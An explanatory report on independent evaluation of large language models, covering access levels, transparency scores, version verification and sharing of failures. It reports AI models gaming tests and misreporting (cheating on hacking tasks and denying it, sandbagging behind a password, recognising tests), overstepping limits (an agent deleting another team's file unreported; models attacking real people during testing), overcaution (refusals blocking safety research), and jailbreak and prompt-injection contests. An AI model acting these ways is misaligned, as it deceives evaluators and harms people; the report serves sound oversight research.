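# Outside scrutiny of large language models: access for independent evaluators and the sharing of lessons from failures

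## What outsiders can and cannot see of a language model

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Such models answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company or group that trains a model is called its *developer*. A handful of companies build the most capable models.

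Most of what the public knows about language models comes from their developers, who choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. Outside scrutiny aims to add other sources. One part of it is testing and inspection by *independent evaluators*, people or organizations outside the developer who are free to report what they find. The other part is getting developers to share what went wrong during training and after release. How much either can achieve depends on who holds which information, and that depends on how a model is made.

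### From raw text to finished product

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of developing a model into six stages. In the first, the developer and its data workers gather text, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a usable form. In the second, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. Those strengths are the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds them can run it and alter it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

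The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer refines it with selected examples, rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones, and alternates between training and testing until the results are satisfactory. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. *Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Developers test many intermediate versions that customers never use, so a large share of the results probably never leaves the company.

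Next the developer combines the model with other components to make a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The difference matters to a tester because a filter in the system can block an answer that the model alone would have given. The developer then deploys the system to customers or to its own staff. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. In the last stage, monitoring, the developer studies feedback and logs, and updates the system.

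Every stage leaves records behind, and the developer holds nearly all of them.

| Information | Who holds it | If the developer keeps the weights | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Hidden, apart from summaries | Usually hidden too |
| Weights | Developer, and anyone who downloads them | Hidden | Visible |
| Internal test results | Developer | Whatever the developer prints | Whatever the developer prints |
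| Logs of use | Whoever runs the model | Hidden, apart from occasional studies | Scattered among many operators |
| Records of failures | Developer, plus operators and users who noticed | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden, though outsiders can look for failures in their own copy |

### What published weights reveal

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download the weights of their main models, which are called *open-weight* models. Others keep the weights on their own servers, and customers use the model through a product or an *API*, an interface that lets outside software send text to a model and receive its answers. These customers have *black-box* access, which means they can see only inputs and outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, and *white-box* access gives full access to the internals.

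Once researchers have downloaded a model, the developer can't quietly change their copy or end their access by closing an account. They can audit the model for faults and biases, repeat published tests and compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists all three among the benefits of release.

The download does not show how the model was made. Researchers often lack the training data, the decisions about what went into it, the details of post-training and the computing set-up, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025). Without these, they cannot verify safety claims or fully explain why the model behaves as it does. If the training data contained the questions on a test, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, and outsiders cannot rule this out while the data remain secret. *Security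 practices in AI development* (2025) notes that this is as true of open-weight models as of closed ones.

Open-weight is therefore a weaker label than open-source, though people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition has become a common reference point, does not require developers to release all their training data. It accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the data, as *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) explains. Few developers provide even that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the definition asks for. Some releases are fuller, such as a Swiss national model that came with its weights, data and training code. Even with a complete recipe, an outsider can't confirm it by repeating the training, because two runs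 on the same data with the same code do not normally produce identical weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this problem with a model whose entire training run outsiders can audit.

The documents that accompany open weights often contain little useful detail. Developers usually publish a *model card* or *system card*, which describes how they trained and tested a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections frequently consist of broad warnings, without test procedures or observed failures. Readers also can't tell whether a model's habits came from training on another model's output. Once many firms run a model on their own machines, even its developer may struggle to get logs that show how people use it.

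Open weights nonetheless give outsiders access to models nearly as capable as the best. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places in one widely used ranking on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four, lagging by about four months.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A more basic difficulty with closed models is that outsiders may be unable to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the developer's safety report. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API and found that outsiders could not confirm this for any of them. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but outsiders cannot verify that those results apply to the model being served.

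Outsiders cannot always match a company's published test results to the model it serves. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers choose among dated versions, and the document does not link those versions to the two names. Anthropic came closest to providing such a link, because it named a fixed version that customers can call. Yet some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest values across several internal versions, including some without safeguards, and outsiders still have only the company's word that the served model matches. DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Chatbots are even harder to check, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version runs the chatbot.

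Abraham and Bucknall measured public documentation, so their results do not show how carefully companies track versions internally. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. The results do show that the obstacle is not purely technical. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, and an evaluator who notes the code can later check that the files are identical.

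### Who the outsiders are

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) defines external researchers as people who work outside a developer, either on a non-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. That covers academics and nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models or arrange for others to test them. Commercial auditors work under contract, usually for the developer whose model or procedures they examine.

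Journalists and users also scrutinize language models, although few of them run formal tests. Reporters have written widely about developers' deals to license text from publishers, about which the developers disclose very little. Users encounter failures that no tester thought to look for, but each user sees only their own conversations. A developer's opponents in court may obtain documents that no evaluator would get by asking, through *legal discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit at which a party can be made to hand over its internal records.

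An outsider's position depends as much on the terms of the work as on their profession. Harrington and Vermeulen distinguish "second-party" research, which the developer authorises and assists, from "third-party" research, which is fully independent of the developer. A university team may do both in the same year. In second-party work, the team may see a model before release, but the developer chooses its members and often the topic too. In the 2024 survey, companies mostly invited outsiders to work on risks that the companies had already made a priority. In third-party work, the team can study what it likes, with whatever access an ordinary customer has. Harrington and Vermeulen also argue against leaving the work to any single organisation, including a government institute, because it would lack some of the expertise needed and would soon become a bottleneck.

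### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of what developers tell outsiders is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model on which others build products; the term covers image generators as well as language models. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Thirty-four items concern how the model is made (data, computing power, cost), thirty concern the model itself (its abilities, risks and release) and thirty-six concern its use and effects.

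| Company | Score, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Open weights for main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 41 | −6 | No |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No |
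| Midjourney | 14 | new | No |
| xAI | 14 | new | No |

(The paper also prints lower totals for Anthropic, 43, and Meta, 28. Only the higher pair yields the published average.)

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable because the index changed each year. In 2024 companies could for the first time submit information they had never published, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers made many items stricter, kept only nine unchanged and added four companies, all of which scored below average. Companies also cooperated less in 2025. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had to prepare the reports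 for six companies themselves.

Some of the decline is still real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, and several withheld facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta released Llama 4 without the kind of technical report that accompanied Llama 2.

Companies disclose the least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points on items about the data's size, languages and subject matter, and about whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce the data. They earned 25% on how people use the models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' impact. Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts that would let others repeat them. Four reported evaluations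 of risks at the time of release. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

Google told the researchers that exact figures on computing power, combined with other details, could give away trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data. They conclude that disclosure is largely a company's own choice, noting that IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM may have had less to lose from openness than a company at the frontier, because its model cost about $10 million to build and sells to businesses that want assurances about data.

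The scores describe the main models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are old by now. Wan and colleagues expected European rules on summaries of training data to bring more disclosure from 2026. The Index also awards points when a developer states a fact, which does not establish that the fact is true. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) likewise audited developers' disclosures about pre-training without inspecting the data.

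### Access and shared lessons

Outsiders need access to check such statements. This ranges from free use of an API for academics to an *embedded assessment*, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Researchers who test without an invitation may also need a *safe harbour*, a promise or law that protects them from lawsuits and account bans if they follow stated rules.

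The other remedy is for developers to share their lessons, either in published training records or in reports of what went wrong later. Suppose a chatbot tends to recommend ten times the safe dose of a certain medicine. That tendency is a *flaw*, a condition that could lead to harm, even if nobody has yet asked about the medicine. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, an *incident* has occurred. If a pharmacist catches the error in time, it is a *near miss*. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as recording cases that caused harm, which excludes near misses, but broader definitions of an incident include them.

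Access alone would leave much undiscovered, because a tester examines one system at one time. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Results vary with the team's make-up, instructions, number of attempts and tools, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. An unannounced update can also make the findings obsolete. Evaluators can use records of failures to learn what the tests missed and decide where to look next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such records alongside outside evaluation because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm.

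Outsiders who have records but no access to the model learn only what somebody noticed and chose to write down, and the company that writes the records may have reasons to leave things out. A reader of the report on the overdose learns that the developer has corrected the fault, but an evaluator with access can check the correction by asking the current version the same question in fifty different wordings.

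## The arguments for outside evaluation, and the objections

A developer that lets outsiders test its model spends time and money and gives up some secrecy. Supporters therefore need to show that outsiders discover things the developer's staff would miss or keep quiet, or that people will believe an outsider's findings where they would doubt the developer's. Critics doubt that outsiders know enough to be useful. They also worry about leaks, poor tests and evaluators who depend too much on the company to risk offending it.

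### The developer's interest in good results

A developer earns more when customers, investors and regulators think well of its model. It also controls the testing and decides what to publish. People who profit from a result and control how it is produced tend to skew it in their favour, sometimes without noticing. If developers do this too, their accounts of their own models are probably too favourable, and someone who gains nothing from a good result should check them.

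Few would dispute the developer's interest or its control, but the claim about how people behave in that position rests mostly on evidence from other industries. Bommasani and colleagues point to energy companies, which had unique knowledge of their effects on the climate and did not fully share it with policymakers or the public.

The evidence about language models is harder to interpret. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited the records of all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. The models solved 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Anthropic had earlier reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on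 Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, without auditing for cheating.

Self-interest does not explain that omission very well. Cheating makes a model look like a better hacker than it is, so a company anxious to appear safe would want the lower score, though one anxious to appear capable might not. Haste would explain the omission equally well. There is still a case for outside review, because an outsider can catch a careless mistake as easily as a self-serving one, but that case then depends less on anyone having bad motives. Outsiders also have motives, and Dreadnode, which published the study, sells security products.

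### Numbers and variety

Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case on the thousands of people who are willing to look for risks in language models, far more than any company employs or contracts. Developers' staff also tend to come from a few places and backgrounds, often unlike those of the people whom AI harms most. If people with different backgrounds notice different faults, a large and varied group of outsiders will find some that the staff miss.

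Public contests provide the best evidence on how the number of testers matters. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The prizes came to $171,800, about ten cents an attempt. The Decoder reported that nearly 2,000 people took part and that every system from a leading company broke its own rules under attack. A contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, but only 1,179 broke a model, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public record of its tests. A developer that hired ten of those people at random could expect two or three to succeed.

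The totals don't show how varied the participants were or how many different weaknesses they found, since a thousand successful attempts may all use the same trick. A large group of testers is also not necessarily independent of developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported the 2025 contest, and a developer could run its own and keep the results private. The totals justify letting many people test a model, but they don't by themselves justify letting those people publish what they find.

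Letting outside evaluators publish their findings also helps protect other companies' models. Bommasani and colleagues note that a *jailbreak*, a message that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, can work on many companies' models, so a developer that keeps one to itself can leave the others exposed.

### Findings that a doubter can accept

A hospital manager choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding whether to act, may not trust the chatbot's developer. They have better reason to accept findings from evaluators whom the developer neither pays nor controls, so those findings can settle questions that the developer's own claims cannot.

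Many working evaluators do not meet the standard set by Bommasani and colleagues, who want assessments free of commercial and contractual ties to developers. They say that readers of an outside test need to know how much time and access the testers had, whether the company paid them and whether it limited what they could disclose. Without those facts, readers can't tell whether a finding is independent or commissioned.

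Government institutes come closer. In 2026 AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI says it has found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A company that published this about its own model would get some credit for candour, but few people would trust its findings about competitors' models.

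### The same test for every company

Because developers choose their own tests, readers can rarely compare one company's results with another's. An outside body can give every model the same tasks. Customers can then choose the safer model, and companies that want those customers have to improve. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top". Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the firm's tracker will start one, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

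Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). One measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) fools the scoring system instead of doing the job. The agent might tamper with the scorer or reach the goal by breaking a rule. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

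Gray Swan tested 20 models on the same 25 scenarios, spread over 11 environments, and repeated every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
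| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Chance could easily change the order at the top of this table, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate might be close to the leader's or to that of Google's best model.

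The cheating scores describe particular models better than they describe companies, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. They also measure only one kind of safety. Google's newest models were among the strongest against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. InternetUA reports that, across 15 attacks, an attacker could expect to compromise Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Because the cheating score is a frequency, destroying a colleague's work counts the same as taking a harmless shortcut.

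Someone also has to recognise the cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test records for it and warned that its figures count only what its detection tool caught, so they are not absolute measures of any model's behaviour. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench records, far below the 37.1% of passes in the Dreadnode study. NIST's figure includes failed attempts as well as passes, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

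Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents other people from fully checking the scoring. A model may also get a low score because it recognised the test and behaved well as a result. The tracker does not cover unreleased models, and companies' employees may be using stronger models than the ones it covers.

### The gap between employees' models and everyone else's

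In late June 2026, AI companies' strongest models were not for sale, and hardly any outside safety researchers could use them. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an online essay, treats this as the start of a widening gap in access between employees and outsiders. Companies might release their best models months late or never. They might add safeguards to the public version that do not apply to staff, or charge too much for heavy use. Outsiders might also lack the tools that employees use to tune a model to a specific task.

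The essay's case for near-equal access rests on the expectation that AI will do a growing share of safety research. Public models will probably trail internal ones by three to six months, and as progress accelerates, the same delay will put outsiders at a greater disadvantage. Giving outside organisations the internal models might therefore help more than increasing their staff tenfold. One researcher commenting on the essay added that most good safety work may happen outside the leading company, since no one can count on their own employer being in the lead.

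The claim about delay is mathematical. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up work at time T, and let δ be the delay. Employees then work U(T)/U(T − δ) times as fast as outsiders. If U grows by the same percentage every month, this ratio stays constant. If the percentage itself rises, the ratio grows even though the delay does not. The essay illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress (its outsider figures for 2028 are guesses):

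| Date | Employees' speed-up in software research | Outsiders, three months behind | Outsiders, six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2× | 1.5× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

With a six-month delay, outsiders would work at about half the employees' speed in June 2028 and at less than a hundredth of it eleven months later. According to the essay, these numbers probably overstate the gap, because AI will help less with outsiders' non-software work than with software. The shape of the curve matters more, because under steady exponential growth outsiders would stay behind by the same factor and the case for urgency would be much weaker. The essay also gave a chance of perhaps 10% that companies would stop selling new generations of models to the general public. Companies have kept releasing new models since then, and Gray Swan's list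 includes new ones from OpenAI and Google in November.

Safeguards turned out to be more of an obstacle than the essay supposed. It reported no complaints from outside safety researchers that refusals were blocking their work, but several complained in the comments. One said that safeguards against hacking had been a "huge issue" for research on keeping AI systems under control. Refusals can also make evaluations inaccurate, because a model that refuses to help with AI research will do badly on a test of AI research whatever its real ability. OpenAI gave the evaluator METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions before release. According to another comment, Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, had no equivalent version of Anthropic's Claude Fable at the time.

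Researchers who study a model need different access from those who use one as an assistant. A researcher who wants help with code needs the strongest model available, while one who studies the model's behaviour may prefer a weaker model that they can retrain and whose internal workings they can examine.

### What insiders know, and the Frontier Model Forum's position

A model's developers know what went into its training, which faults appeared and how they tried to correct them. An outsider with only a few weeks' access may use the model clumsily and underestimate it, or report a weakness as if it were new when the staff already know about it. Few people are both skilled at testing models and expert in a field such as biological weapons. Evaluators also lack common technical standards, so their results may not be comparable.

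The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, similarly holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's own safety work but not replace it, and that they help "in appropriate contexts". It considers them most valuable when a model is near or past the point at which its abilities could enable severe harm, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the company lacks the expertise. For a model well short of that point, it thinks checking selected results may be enough. Developers would choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, and would give them only the information they need.

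Much of the reply comes from the Forum's own account. It says that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as programming errors, biased scoring or results that change with slight rewording. Outsiders who review the developer's reasoning can catch it treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Inside knowledge does not prevent such mistakes, and familiarity may cause some of them. If outsiders know too little, the developer can give them documents and time with its staff.

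The harder question is who decides whether a context is appropriate. Suppose a developer's own test places a model well below the danger point, so the developer decides that outsiders need to do only a light check. If the test was wrong, the people most likely to notice the error will not be examining the model closely.

### Leaks and dangerous access

Each outsider with special access could leak a trade secret or have a password stolen by a spy. To measure what a model can do, evaluators may need a version with reduced safeguards, which would be more dangerous than the public one if misused. Testing can also cause harm itself. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests.

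Bommasani and colleagues answer that developers can disclose far more than they do now before openness conflicts with the need for secrecy. Competitors already know some of what a company withholds, so publishing it would do the company little harm. General descriptions of a risk rarely help an attacker, and a researcher who finds a specific weakness can warn the companies that need to fix it before telling the public. When information is too sensitive to publish, developers can still share it with a government that has good information security.

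These points deal with disclosure better than with deep access, whose security risks grow with what the evaluator can reach. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* addresses those risks more directly, arguing that companies will increasingly want systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access, and that the same protections would make it easier to admit outsiders. The commenter thinks a company could admit about one outsider for every five employees with access, at little or no extra risk. That seems plausible for people who use a model through a well-guarded interface, but much less so for anyone who needs a copy of the weights.

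### Weak tests and false comfort

People trust a clean result from an outside body more than a company's assurance, so an undeserved clean result can do more harm than no test at all. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that readers may take tests before release as a promise of safety. The tests are often too weak to support such a promise. Cheating by a model can also spoil a result, and instructions alone do not stop it. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and added explicit threats of failure, the measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four.

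Developers' own tests have the same weaknesses, so this objection is no reason to prefer them. Outsiders also exposed much of the cheating. But the objection does affect how anyone should use the results. Failing to find a fault does not show that there is none, so outside evaluation is much more reliable when it reports a fault than when it clears a model.

### Dependence on the company's goodwill

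Evaluators usually need a company's invitation to see a model before release, and a company that dislikes their findings can decline to invite them again. Even without a threat, this can influence what evaluators test, how they word their results and whether they complain in public. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks more broadly whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

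The discussion beneath *Model access for third-parties* shows what this dependence can look like. When researchers asked whether METR had versions of released models without the restrictions on AI research, a person who develops METR's testing methods was unsure how much they could share. This person described METR as "not very adversarial" towards the companies day to day, and thought it would usually raise a problem with an unreleased model privately and publish it in the evaluation report later. Another commenter argued that METR was right not to reveal any special access, because other organisations would then pester the companies for the same access. A third found it strange that safety researchers were making the companies' arguments for them.

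In its defence, METR says that it keeps editorial control over its reports and always states which version it tested. Editorial control protects what an evaluator writes about a model it has seen, but the evaluator can still lose access to the next one. Payment creates a similar problem for commercial auditors.

An evaluator can test public models as an ordinary customer, without an invitation. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to developers, as Faisal notes. But a tester who relies on public access must wait for the release, and by then the company's employees may have been using the model for months.

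## What each level of access lets an evaluator find out

An evaluator who can only question a model learns less than one who can retrain it or watch its internal calculations. The size of this difference has been in dispute since 2023, when Bucknall and Trager published *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a study of the access that different kinds of research need. They reviewed published papers, interviewed researchers and sorted access into five kinds: collecting answers from a model, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background information such as the training data.

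Bucknall and Trager wanted a middle option between publishing a model's weights and shutting outsiders out. They adopted the idea of *structured access*, which the researcher Toby Shevlane had defined as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should prevent harmful use and stop users from evading them by altering or copying the model. Bucknall and Trager wanted to provide this access through a special API for trusted researchers. They found that collecting a model's answers was enough for many evaluations at the time. But researchers had dropped some projects for lack of a suitable model, and they often could not explain their results because they did not know how the model was made.

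Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model has far too many possible inputs for questions alone to rule out a fault. They therefore called for white-box access and *outside-the-box* access, their term for access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, disagreed within weeks in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe. She argued that an auditor has to decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for whoever repairs it. Her audits use all the records she can get of how a system treated real people, so she does not have to guess which inputs would reveal a problem. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not mind how it reasons.

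That reply is strong for a system that has been making decisions about people for years, but an unreleased language model has no such history, and some of the harms that worry its evaluators may be too rare for tests to catch. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Later experiments partly support each side.

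### Black-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can find out whether a model will do a certain thing, how often it does so on a given set of questions, and whether its safeguards withstand a given set of attacks. These findings come from testing the system itself, and the same test works on models of any design.

The evaluator often can't tell why a model failed. Suppose a model is asked to break into fifty practice computers and gets into two. It may lack the skill, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answers. An evaluator who attributes the result to lack of skill risks a *false negative*, missing a dangerous ability the model has. The opposite error, a *false positive*, is reporting an ability or fault the model doesn't have, which can happen when it has memorised the solutions to a test.

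Developers can reduce the first kind of error without revealing the model's internals. They can supply a *helpful-only* version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and let the evaluator switch off the filters. The evaluator can then test ability on this version and safeguards on the public one. Readers need both results, because the helpful-only results exaggerate what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while the public version's results understate what someone with a working jailbreak could get.

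Developers can also show the evaluator the model's full reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers may see only a summary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the full text can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's abilities. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions did not match how they had reached them, so the text is useful evidence but not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

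### How many tries a rare behaviour takes

Suppose a fraction p of a model's replies are dangerous. The chance that one reply is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent replies are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the evaluator needs about 3/p replies.

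| Share of replies that are dangerous | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 tries | Dangerous replies per day at 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A test of 1,000 tries would thus miss a one-in-10,000 behaviour about nine times out of ten, while the public service produced it a thousand times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in use. By the same formula, an evaluator who sees 1,000 harmless replies can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 dangerous replies a day from the public service.

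All this assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to go wrong. But each prompt has its own probability of failure, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the choice of prompts matters a great deal. If one prompt in 10,000 always sets off the behaviour and the others never do, a thousand different prompts drawn at random from real use have a 9.5% chance of including a bad one. A hundred prompts asked ten times each have only a 1% chance, because the repeats add nothing. Repeats also add almost nothing if the evaluator has set the model to always pick the most likely next word, since it will then give much the same answer each time.

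Extra tries can't correct for a model that recognises the test, or for test prompts that are unlike real ones. The public will ask things that no evaluator thought of, and attackers will look for the prompts that work.

Jones and colleagues tried to make up for the limited number of prompts an evaluator can test by forecasting the risk from a larger number. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce the bad behaviour, even if it had not yet produced it, and extrapolated the trend in the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method still depends on the test prompts resembling those in real use.

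Another shortcut would be to make the model produce its rare failures on demand, so that evaluators could study them. With plain sampling, a failure that has probability p takes 1/p tries on average to appear. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model, picked out those with unusual features such as profanity, and tested whether methods that use less compute could produce similar ones. Instructing the model to produce them took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples. Training it on real examples worked better, but it took about a million runs to catch up with the low-compute methods. None of the methods combined low compute with representative examples.

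### Grey-box access

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word before it picks one. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous sentence from a single run, even if that chance is only one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues relied on this method for most of their experiments. The method gives the probability of one exact wording, but a dangerous answer can usually be worded in many ways.

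Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning. Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can estimate what a thief could get from stolen weights, or a customer from a fine-tuning service if the developer sells one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) covers both fine-tuning attacks and attacks on a model's *activations*, the intermediate values it calculates while processing text. Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included neither, although anyone who downloaded those models could have tried both.

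*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, is the clearest test of what fine-tuning adds. It studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its true ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

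In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models and run lie detectors on their activations, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. The sandbagger it missed had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its answers looked natural. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

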